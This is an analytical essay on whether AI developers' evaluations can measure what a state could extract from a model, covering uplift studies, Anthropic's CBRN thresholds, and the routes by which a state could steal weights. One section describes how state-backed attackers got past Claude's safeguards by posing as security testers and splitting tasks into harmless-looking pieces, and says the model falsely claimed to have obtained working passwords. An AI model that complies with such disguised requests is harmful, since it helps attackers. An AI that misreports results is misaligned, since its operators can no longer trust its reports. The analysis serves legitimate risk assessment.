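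The agencies' record on maximum capability is much weaker. *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, another chapter of the WMD Commission's 2005 report, found that assessments of biological weapons programmes often rested on assumptions unsupported by data. The agencies wrongly had "high confidence" that Iraq had an active programme, and they underestimated the ambition of al-Qaeda's efforts in Afghanistan. A senior CIA official told the commission that his colleagues knew no more about the biological threat than they had five years earlier, and that in another five years "we will know even less". The Washington Times (2005) reported that the commission also found the agencies knew "disturbingly little" about the most dangerous weapons programmes, including those of Iran and North Korea.

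One of the commission's explanations was a lack of expertise. Analysts studying a foreign nuclear programme can consult thousands of Americans who work on nuclear programmes themselves, but those studying biological weapons had nobody comparable to consult because the United States had ended its own biological weapons programme 35 years earlier. The commission also heard that biological weapons analysts rarely tested alternative explanations systematically.

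These findings are more than twenty years old, and the agencies may have improved a lot since then, but outsiders can't easily tell. The commission's report on the agencies' failures left out most of its material on how they collected biological intelligence because that material was too secret to publish.

Better spying would not remove all the uncertainty about a state's capability, because very few people inside the state may know the facts. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop work on weapons and destroy stocks, and the commission thought that doubts would have lingered even if a spy had reached one of them. In 1990 reportedly only four people in the Soviet leadership knew everything about the biological programme. Boris Yeltsin later complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies and that he could not find out what was happening,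 though he may not have tried very hard. A foreign agency will struggle to learn what a state's laboratories could achieve with ten times the money if the state's own president can't learn what they are doing now.

Barnett and Thiergart describe the problem as one of classified information. Classified files may record a state's current capability, but there may be no record of its maximum capability, because that depends on projects the state has never tried.

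### Why access to AI moves the maximum

Even a perfect estimate of a state's maximum capability would go out of date as better AI models became available. What a state can achieve depends heavily on its scarcest resource, and a model may supply some of that resource.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs 900 person-years of specialist labour, followed by two years of construction that extra staff cannot shorten. A state with 100 suitable specialists would need eleven years. If AI could do two thirds of the specialists' work, the same state would need five years, but even if AI did all of it, the project would still take two. A state that was short of construction equipment rather than specialists might gain almost nothing. The same model could therefore raise one state's maximum capability a great deal and another's hardly at all. To predict the change, testers would have to know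 what was holding each state back, which is among the things it would most want to hide.

An estimate based on what a state did before a model existed cannot include what that state could do with the model. Barnett and Thiergart add that an AI system trained on unusual data, such as genomes, might notice threats that people have missed. No record of earlier programmes would contain those threats. More recent cases, such as the 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used AI to do much of the work, help only a little because observed uses establish only a minimum capability.

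Testers want to know a state's maximum capability so that they can decide how thoroughly to test a model, but that maximum depends partly on what the model can do. It also depends on every other model the state can use, including any it has stolen or developed in secret. When a company publishes a powerful model's weights, the maximum may rise for many states on the same day.

AI may also make some of a state's aims harder to achieve. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their software, which would make some of an intelligence agency's existing tools useless. If defenders also became better at detecting intrusions, the public would hear about advanced operations more often, even if states were achieving less. An estimate of a state's maximum capability should therefore be dated and specify which models it assumes the state and its targets are using.

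## Whether AI adds to what states can already do

The elicitation gap would matter much less if states had little to gain from AI models. Barnett and Thiergart concede part of this point, accepting that a state with good chemists may find it easier to use them than to spend heavily on a model. Taken further, this point becomes an objection to testing for state misuse at all.

### The case for concentrating on novices

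A state weapons laboratory already employs people who know most of what a language model could tell them, and it has documents that no AI developer has seen. Its scientists may well get more out of a model than any tester would. But if they get only explanations they could have written themselves, the model hasn't made the state more dangerous.

Novices start with almost no capability, so a model that explains each step could make a harmless person dangerous. There are also far more novices than weapons programmes, and the fear of retaliation that restrains a government may not deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

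The objection is also practical. Testers can recruit novices, and can probably get as much out of a model as a novice could, but they can't recruit a foreign weapons programme. A developer with a limited testing budget might reasonably spend it on measuring how much a model helps novices.

### Amazon's study of novices

Amazon followed this reasoning in one of the largest uplift studies so far. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an unnamed frontier model before its release. In the study, 527 participants wrote plans for CBRN attacks, and 67 experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

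For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have completed a degree in the subject. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500. The nuclear scenario had no minimum requirement, and its attacker was a smuggler with $75,000 who wanted to acquire material for one weapon and get it across a border. The scenario didn't involve designing a weapon, the task a state programme would most likely want help with.

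Gupta and colleagues divided the participants into three groups. The control-only group planned for one day with ordinary internet search. The treatment-only group also planned for one day but had the model from the start. The crossover group spent six hours planning without the model, then four hours on a second day revising the same plans with it.

This let the researchers measure two kinds of uplift. They measured how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch ("generative" uplift) by comparing the treatment-only group with everyone who had planned without the model. They measured how much it helped people improve a plan they already had ("revisionist" uplift) by comparing the crossover group's two versions. They counted uplift as material only if some score rose by at least 10% of its range in both comparisons and both rises were statistically significant.

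| Type of weapon | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance that a plan would deliver the weapon or material | Benchmark from past plots | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The model often gave expert-level instruction, but it produced material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters in response. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the limits when they retested it.

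The crossover group got both the model and four extra hours, and no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the revisionist uplift may come from the extra time. Requiring uplift in both comparisons reduces this problem. The estimated chances of success are only expert opinion, since nobody could carry out the plans, and the benchmarks differ a lot between types of weapon. The radiological benchmark is low because only 3 of 42 known plots led to an attack. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, the plots come from a database of non-state actors, so even the standard for a worrying plan assumes that the attacker is not a state.

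### Why Amazon left out skilled actors

Gupta and colleagues excluded people with medium or high skill because they can already plan or carry out an attack without a model, so including them would inflate the model's measured effect by mixing in their existing ability. Most developers' safety policies also focus on whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, so results for experts would not help developers decide whether to release a model.

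The concern about mixing can be addressed simply by comparing experts who have the model with equally skilled experts who don't. Amazon's study makes this comparison for novices. According to Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier work, OpenAI made it in 2024 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A harder problem is that experts' plans may already score so high without the model that the grading scale leaves little room to show improvement.

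The point about policies is fair for Amazon, whose own policy concerns people without expertise. It explains why the study didn't measure experts, but it is not evidence that experts gain little.

A state's scientists might gain more from AI than novices do. The survey describes a trial in which 153 novices did real laboratory work. Access to AI made no significant difference to the main result, though it helped modestly with some intermediate steps. Good advice may help people less if they lack the skill to act on it, and a state's scientists have that skill.

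### Who gains most depends on the measure

Even with perfect data, testers would have to decide what counts as a large gain. Here are invented figures for three actors, each attempting their own project.

| Actor | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Relative gain | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 1% | 10 times | 0.9 |
| Expert team | 20% | 30% | 1.5 times | 10 |
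| Top state programme | 90% | 91%, and two years sooner | 1.01 times | 1 |

The novice gains by far the most in relative terms, but the expert team gains the most in percentage points. The top programme's gain of one percentage point is small, but still larger than the novice's 0.9.

The time saved could matter much more. Suppose the programme would finish in year ten without the model and in year eight with it. A rival government assessing the programme's chance of success by year nine would see it rise from zero to 91%. With that deadline, the strongest actor gains the most from the model.

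The number of actors also matters. If 1,000 novices try, the model adds nine expected successes, compared with one for ten expert teams and 0.01 for a single top programme. If only 100 novices try, it adds 0.9, slightly less than for the expert teams. These totals weight every success equally, but a state's weapon might kill many more people than a novice's.

The objection is therefore strongest when the concern is how many people could carry out an attack at all, and much weaker when it is how soon a hostile state will have a weapon. A developer that reports only relative gains has in effect chosen to focus on the risk from novices.

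### What a state could still gain

AI could help a state do something that nobody has done before. Existing experts could not replace the model in that case, and even the strongest programme would start from zero. This would be the most serious kind of uplift for a leading state, but it has the least evidence behind it so far, because the experts who have tested Anthropic's models for help with new weapons have repeatedly found the models' original ideas weak.

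The claim that AI could help states by automating work is better supported, especially for cyber operations. RAND's estimate that a top state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year implies that staff are one of its limits. If models did the routine work, the same staff could attack many more targets, even if they could have carried out each attack themselves. Testers who check only whether a model can do things that a state's experts can't would miss this increase.

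A model could also speed up a project that a state would have finished anyway, if a shortage of specialists is what holds it up.

Whether AI would help states conceal a weapons programme is more speculative. A programme that needs fewer people has fewer who might defect, and a model could give a small team outside expertise without anyone else learning of the programme. That could ease the problem Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in past weapons programmes, where secrecy kept people from sharing what they knew. But scientists who type their questions into a foreign company's product give that company evidence of their work, so the benefit is mostly for states that can run a model themselves.

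Weaker state programmes may have the most to gain from AI, because they may have money, laboratories and competent scientists but nobody who has mastered one crucial step. Training such a person may take years, and trying to recruit one abroad could expose the programme. A model that could do that person's job might make the project possible, but it would add little for a leading state that already employs several such people.

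### Anthropic's threshold for state programmes

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold called CBRN-4 to its safety policy. It applied to models that could substantially uplift the CBRN weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists three ways a model might provide such uplift: designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatically reducing technical barriers. The threshold therefore covered several of the replies to the objection, including the one about speed.

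A model that crossed CBRN-4 would have needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic had also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards in time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company also replaced its fixed rules for testing, such as spending 1% of a model's computation on elicitation, with more general requirements. One of these was to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries, which became a demanding standard once the adversary was a state programme.

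### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6

Most of Anthropic's evidence was about biology. The company ran no specific tests of its own for chemical weapons, and it left testing for radiological and nuclear weapons to the NNSA, which gave it only high-level metrics and guidance.

Anthropic's automated biology tests had become too easy to rule out much. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 was its first model to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a set of short computational biology tests. The model also scored 60% on a set of questions about unusual, harmless biological engineering, while people with biology doctorates scored 14% on some of the same questions. Anthropic considered scores on these questions only weak evidence of whether a model could help with novel weapons, because nobody knew what score should cause concern.

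The company therefore relied mainly on trials with people. In one, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological workflows. Those with access to the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. However, the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Opus 4.6 also helped no more than the previous model, Opus 4.5, though with only 20 participants, the trial could have missed a modest difference between the two models.

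In the other trial, experts wrote a detailed protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders looked for up to 18 critical failures, meaning errors that would make the protocol unworkable. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important sign of growing capability, but after consulting experts it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which made the result less likely to raise concern. The change didn't affect the outcome, because the experts who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

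Results from different versions of this trial are hard to compare, because the time allowed also changed:

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

Experts who had more time made fewer critical failures, even though Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5. Three results are too few to separate the effect of time from that of the model. But a state team would have months or years, and nobody knows how many critical failures it would still make.

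More than a dozen specialists also red-teamed the model. They found it useful for summarising research and generating ideas quickly, but it did not consistently produce new insights. It was overconfident, invented citations and was bad at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. CAISI spent a week testing the model with other parts of the US government, but Anthropic's card doesn't include the results.

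These trials weaken the claim that experts have little to gain. Biologists with doctorates doubled their scores, and Anthropic reports that groups with the model had significantly fewer critical failures in the virology trial. Amazon found no material uplift for novices in biology. The studies used different models, tasks and scoring, so they don't establish that experts gain more than novices, but they also don't support the assumption that experts gain less.

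The trials did not come close to imitating a state programme. Twenty people working for three days is a small effort even for RAND's OC3 tier, which allows ten people for several months. Anthropic also didn't measure how much Opus 4.6 would speed up a whole programme, although substantial acceleration was one way to cross the CBRN-4 threshold. It did conclude that the model offered "meaningful acceleration" for biological research and brainstorming. Its judgment that the model was below the threshold therefore depends partly on the difference between "meaningful" and "substantial" acceleration.

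### Why ruling it out was becoming difficult

Zhang's summary that Anthropic could not confidently rule out CBRN-4 for Opus 4.6 omits Anthropic's judgment that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic said this was less clear than it would have liked and that it still had "a substantial degree of uncertainty". It expected that clearly ruling out CBRN-4 might soon be difficult or impossible with its existing methods.

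Anthropic gave two reasons for the difficulty. The model scored so well on the early tests that the tests could no longer show it lacked the relevant abilities. The company also had a limited understanding of the threat actors, which capabilities mattered, and how those capabilities would translate into real danger, which it attributed partly to "information access restrictions".

That is a developer's own account of the secrecy problem Barnett and Thiergart described in 2024. It shows that missing information about attackers had already weakened an actual rule-out.

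### Two new versions of the threshold

Later that February, Anthropic replaced its whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer mentions state programmes in its threshold for the most serious chemical and biological weapons, and gives "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example. The company revised the threshold again in May 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect in July, keeps the May wording.

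| Date | Who might use the model | Help that would cross the threshold | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantial uplift in developing weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced expert-backed teams | Significant help in making or obtaining weapons and deploying them | Chemical and biological, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
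| May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Replacing scarce experts, so that the team could complete the whole process from design to deployment | Novel chemical and biological, with potential consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse |

In notes explaining the new terms in its current policy, Anthropic gives the example of a well-resourced team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. The scarce experts are perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists. The model must enable something that the team could not have done without recruiting one of these specialists, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

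Such a team might have a budget between RAND's limits for OC3 and OC4. A small state's weapons programme could fit the description, but a top-priority operation by a leading state would have far more money and might already employ the specialists.

The May revision lowered the level of damage required to cross the threshold from far worse than COVID-19 to about as bad. But the model must now replace the missing expert, rather than just provide significant help. A model that doubled the speed of a programme with its own specialists would not obviously meet that condition.

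In February, Anthropic also changed what it plans to do when a model crosses the threshold. It now plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and to share its findings about the most worrying threats with policymakers. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including stronger security against theft, but no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own.

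States still appear in another part of the policy, which concerns AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. This part covers energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, so it could include conventional weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that no users, including those backed by "top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. However, its tests for this threshold currently measure only AI research, which it considers easier to assess, so they would not directly show whether a model could speed up a state's work on missiles, for example.

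### Results since the revision

The revision may have affected the June 2026 result for Mythos 5. Anthropic placed the model below the threshold even though it could help well-resourced actors. Under the February wording, which covered significant help, the result might have been different if that help extended to weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.

Anthropic has released several models since then. In summaries from October 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that none of the following had crossed the novel-weapons threshold:

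| Model | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Modest gains over Mythos 5 in automated tests, but experts found weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Performance similar to Mythos 5.1, and experts found that it had not overcome that model's weaknesses |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Estimated to be well below Opus 5.5, and struggled with long, open-ended research |
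| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Automated tests only, and estimated to be well below Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 |

The findings on Opus 5.5 are the most informative about states. Experts found that the model struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on the abstracts of papers. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the relevant field did not notice.

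That last weakness would protect against some users much more than others. A team of recent graduates might follow a wrong answer for months, while a state's specialists could spot the mistake and use whatever else was correct. The evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model can't replace a scarce expert, but it is much less reassuring about a programme that already has the expert and wants a fast assistant.

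For Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reasoned mainly by comparison with models it had already judged to be below the threshold. This saves a lot of work when a new model is clearly weaker, but any mistake in judging the stronger model carries over to the new one. The comparison also isn't always simple, since Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test.

Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 are below the threshold, but it still restricts some help with biology research that could be used for harm, both in Opus 5.5 and in the public version of Mythos 5.1. Its policy describes similar measures for models that cross the threshold. So the company does not seem to treat its finding as proof that these models are safe in expert hands.

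### Did the threat change, or the testing?

Anthropic said it made the May revision "to better track the threat model of concern". In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, it described the new wording as a clarification of what it had always meant. It thought its earlier arguments that models were below the old threshold would also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors company policies, includes the passage in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* and points out that Anthropic made this judgment on its own and that outside reviewers might disagree.

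Anthropic justified the February rewrite differently, arguing that the overall danger depends on what all developers do, so a pause by one company could leave the world less safe if careless competitors carried on. It also said it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The policy's summary of changes does not explain why "state programs" became "expert-backed teams".

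There is a good case that the revised threshold describes the threat better. "Moderately resourced state programs" covers governments with very different problems, some of which AI could not help solve. The May wording identifies what a programme might lack and what a model would have to provide. It also covers private groups, since one with the same money and staff as a small state's programme would be just as dangerous with the same help.

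The limits of testing may also have contributed to the change in wording. In February, Anthropic admitted that restrictions on information had limited its understanding of threat actors. Under the May wording, it needs to know much less about them, because it can ask specialists whether a model does a specialist's work without knowing which steps are holding back any particular government. Anthropic has not given this as a reason for the change, and the timing alone doesn't prove that it was one.

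A more cynical explanation is that the company changed the wording to avoid an expensive obligation. This is possible, but by May crossing the threshold no longer committed the company to a pause, so it had less to gain from avoiding that result. It also lowered the damage required, which would be an odd choice if it only wanted to make the threshold harder to cross.

Anthropic is probably right that its older arguments still work. If Opus 4.6 could not produce a workable protocol or a highly creative plan, it could not replace a leading specialist either. But a model that could not replace a specialist could still substantially accelerate a state programme, which was enough to cross the 2025 threshold. Speed is also one of the gains that experts noticed most often in Opus 4.6. The revised threshold is therefore a reasonable test for programmes that lack a few key people, but it is of little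 use for assessing strong programmes that would mainly save time.

### What states have done with AI so far

Tests can only estimate what a state might gain from AI, so the few cases of actual use are valuable. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations around the world. The company had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

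Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a few important decisions in each attack. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and dividing it into tasks that looked harmless on their own. The model also made mistakes, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret.

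The campaign is good evidence that a state-sponsored group can find a model worth using even with its own skilled hackers. The group relied mostly on widely available hacking tools, so the model seems to have saved labour rather than given the group methods it could not otherwise have used. This fits the argument about automation much better than the one about novel capabilities.

It is harder to say how much the model added. Nobody knows how many organisations the group would have attacked without the model, or whether it would have broken into the same ones. The estimate of 80% to 90% measures the model's share of the work, not uplift. If the group's staff could have done that work just as quickly, the uplift would have been small. Anthropic also published few technical details that outsiders could check, so they have to rely largely on its account.

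The case is also unusual because the attackers used a product whose developer could see what they were doing. If a state ran its own copy of a model, the developer would see nothing. Published cases will therefore tend to come from groups that risked using a monitored service, perhaps because it offered a better model than they could run themselves.

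## How the gap changes the threat model for advanced AI

Whether a developer can notice a state misusing a model depends on how the state got it. The state could use the developer's monitored service, steal the weights, download published weights, or train its own model. An evaluation can be informative about misuse of the service but almost irrelevant to the other routes.

| How the state gets the model | Does evaluator-only access still give testers an advantage? | Do the developer's safeguards and monitoring still work? | Does the developer's evaluation govern the risk? |
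|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored service | Yes. Testers can remove refusals and retrain the model, and the state can't | Yes, though a skilled user may evade them | Mostly, because the developer can restrict or withdraw the service |
| Stolen weights | No. The state has the same freedom as the testers | No | Only if the developer planned for theft and acted on the results beforehand |
| Published weights | No | No. Users can train the refusals away | Only until publication, which nobody can reverse |
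| The state's own model | No. Outside testers have no access to it | No | No |

### The monitored service

Testers are in their strongest position when the state has to use the developer's service, because the state's specialists must then get past refusals and filters on a system the developer monitors. If the developer notices them, it can close their accounts and fix whatever weakness they used.

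Safeguards against misuse mostly assume a user less capable than a state. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), most of the help a model could give with CBRN weapons involves slow processes and repeated conversations. The company's filters therefore look for long chains of specific questions, as Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. A state programme stuck on one step might need only a few answers, and its questions could look like ordinary research.

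Anthropic has tried to prepare for stronger users. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety plans, includes a target of building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which might help the company stay ahead of state-sponsored teams. In October 2026 Anthropic compared this system with entrants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. The system did at least as well as the best human entry in all 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of filters. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

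That is a big improvement on earlier testing, but bounty hunters' results don't show what an intelligence service could do. A state with a capable model could presumably also automate its own search for jailbreaks, although thousands of suspicious attempts might give it away.

Monitoring matters more as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models can now do some military and intelligence tasks that only a few highly trained experts could do before. Anthropic took this as a reason for safeguards on its own service, including a new classifier. None of these safeguards would work on a copy of the model running on a government's computers.

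### What theft takes away

Theft of the model's weights matters most to Barnett and Thiergart's argument because it gives the attacker the full access that was supposed to be the testers' advantage. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 50 points on some scale. Testers with full access get it to 40, and a more skilled state that has to use the monitored service gets it to 30. The developer concludes that the model is safe enough to release. If the state then steals the weights, it can remove the refusals, retrain the model and apply its greater skill, and it might reach 55. The developer's conclusion would then be wrong, even though the testers measured correctly and the state stole the same model they tested.

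Publishing the weights has the same effect as theft, but a developer that plans to publish can first test what an attacker could do with them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and keep the model private if the results are bad. A thief can choose when to take the weights, which already exist during training and internal use. RAND includes both among the environments that a developer has to protect. A state might therefore take a version that has had no safety training, or one that the developer would have decided not to release.

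Stolen weights are also cheap to use. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens produced. These figures are from 2024, but running a model probably still costs far less than training one. Even at its $10 million ceiling, an OC4 operation would cost about an eighth as much as training GPT-4 did. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights and thinks an attacker might be able to work it out from them.

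A state can also keep trying. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the state made ten attempts a year, it would have about an 18% chance of at least one success in the first year and about 45% over three years. (This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the developer learns nothing from the failures.)

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined a security level (SL) for each of its five tiers of attacker.

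| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Standard commercial security products and multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Weights stored only on servers, and compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder, and two independent layers of security |
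| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state institutions | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation.

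### What developers say they can withstand

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added more than 100 security controls designed to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups. It did not design them to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Perrigo reported that Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to state attackers, but aimed to deter them by the time its models needed the next level of protection.

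Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these actors' ability to do harm. This reasoning is partly circular. Anthropic accepts that a state could steal the weights because tests suggest the state would gain little from them, but the tests are reassuring about a highly skilled actor partly because that actor does not have the weights. A state that could outdo the testers would undermine both claims.

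Anthropic had a better reason for leaving out staff members working for a foreign state. It was worried that large numbers of novices would get an unguarded model, and it thought a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. That is sensible for novices, though a state that stole the weights could publish them or lose them to another thief. RAND counts at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

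Anthropic's current position is more ambitious, but it still doesn't claim it can keep out a leading state. In its safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights, but cannot promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. It has built prototype environments to learn how extreme security would change its work, though these left out much of the physical security that would be involved. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

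The timing may be a problem because Anthropic's target date for a general hardening of its systems is July 2027, but it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons or the one for automated research. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation on its own. SL4 also falls short of the policy's aim for automated research, which covers even users backed by top-tier states. RAND designed SL4 to withstand such states' standard operations, so it might not stop a state that made stealing the model a top priority.

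Anthropic says the level of security should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible governance regime. If the leading states agreed to such a regime, which they have not yet done, SL4 might be enough against everyone else.

### The developer's own government

RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. But it warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home. Its list of ways to steal weights also includes a military takeover.

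Unlike a foreign intelligence service, a government can order a domestic company's staff to cooperate or make access a condition of a contract. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced models guard against misuse by insiders, including the chief executive, but this would help little against a lawful order. Anthropic's exception for actors bound by a governance regime could make the problem worse, because the government that enforces the rules may also have the easiest access to the model.

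A developer that claims its model is safe from state misuse should therefore say whether it has considered misuse by its own government. If it has not, the claim covers only foreign states.

### Are the thieves the ones who would benefit?

Google DeepMind argues that the actors who would gain the most help with CBRN weapons from a model are unlikely to pose much of a theft threat, which is a reason to worry less about stolen weights. If the argument is right, the states that can steal a model don't much need its help with these weapons, so expensive security against them would do little to prevent CBRN attacks.

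This argument is good for novices but less convincing for states. A leading weapons programme might still save time by using a model. Skill at hacking and at weapons work also don't always go together. A fairly poor country that spends heavily on cyber operations, such as North Korea, might be able to steal a model but lack specialists in a particular field. And a state that has the weights can give them to an ally or proxy that couldn't have stolen them.

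Google DeepMind's reasoning also applies only to CBRN weapons. In cyber operations, the agencies most capable of stealing a model are probably among those that would use it most.

### Published weights and states' own models

RAND sees no further value in protecting particular copies of a model once its developer has published it. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguard tests might be difficult or impossible for a model with published weights to pass, because users could probably remove the safeguards with further training. Evaluation before publication is therefore the last chance to prevent misuse, and it has to allow for every improvement users might make later.

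Securing a closed model keeps its dangerous capabilities from states only until another company publishes a model that can do the same tasks, which states can then download. If published models trailed the best closed ones by a year, perfect security would keep a new capability from most states for about a year. That delay could still be valuable, because governments could use it to prepare.

The cost of catching up has been falling. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, with hardware prices unchanged, the $78 million estimated for GPT-4 would fall to slightly under $10 million in two years, which is within the budget of a single OC4 operation. A state would also need data and competent researchers, and would only have matched a two-year-old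 model. But if that older model could already do something dangerous, the two-year delay would not make others much safer.

States can shorten the wait by stealing the techniques behind AI models instead of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such theft could save an adversary years of work. Techniques are harder to protect than weights because they exist in researchers' heads, conversations and documents, as well as in code. Stolen techniques could help a state build a comparable model even if the developer's weights stay secure.

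When a state trains its own model, or has a domestic company do it, no foreign developer's release decision affects the risk. Foreign evaluations can still serve as a warning. If American testers find that a new model can do something dangerous, governments can expect models with similar capabilities to appear elsewhere, perhaps without published tests. But ruling out a danger in one company's model shows very little about what a state could do with a different one.

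### Assuming that the model can help

When experts cannot rule out a dangerous capability, a developer can act as though the model has it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo that the company did not claim to know the model was risky, only that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out."

The burden was reasonable because the concern was novices, and Anthropic already had filters and security measures that worked fairly well against them. Equivalent protection against a leading state would require SL5 security and filters that the state's specialists couldn't get past. A developer that assumes its model could help a state may therefore have no adequate safeguards, and might have to withhold the model.

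The assumption could also come to apply to every new model. Anthropic already finds that its quick biology tests can't settle whether the risk is low or high. If doubt alone triggered the strictest measures, almost every leading model from now on would trigger them. Anthropic also found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting governments and other companies to act.

Treating doubt as a reason for caution is still better than treating it as evidence of safety. But developers should describe a conclusion reached this way as an assumption, which US analysts failed to do when they assessed Iraq's weapons programs in 2002.

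### Adding a safety margin

A developer could also require its test results to stay well below the dangerous level, so that a state somewhat better than the testers at eliciting capabilities would still not reach it. With a margin of *m*, the developer would release a model only if T + *m* is less than L. This works as long as the elicitation gap, A − T, is no larger than *m*.

Choosing *m* is difficult. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped it in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. On the benchmark of software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05, but with better tools it scored 0.71 on a single attempt. If 0.5 had been the dangerous level, a margin of 0.3 would have seemed generous given the lower score, yet it would have been too small.

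Margins are easier to justify for computation, because performance tends to rise fairly steadily with the budget. In AISI's illustration, each doubling of the budget added between five and six percentage points. Testers with a tenth of a state's budget would be a little over three doublings behind, so they could add about 18 points to their result. They would have to check that the trend held for the model and task they were testing. Margins also can't correct for a route to harm that nobody tested, because there is no score to adjust.

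### Relying on security

A safety case can also rest on the claim that a state cannot get the model, instead of the claim that the model could not help the state. An important advantage is that a security team can work to stop anyone from copying the model, which is a very large file, without knowing which step a foreign weapons programme is stuck on or being able to recognise the solution.

The size of a model's weights helps defenders. RAND notes that leading models take up terabytes of storage, and Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, which would give defenders time to notice.

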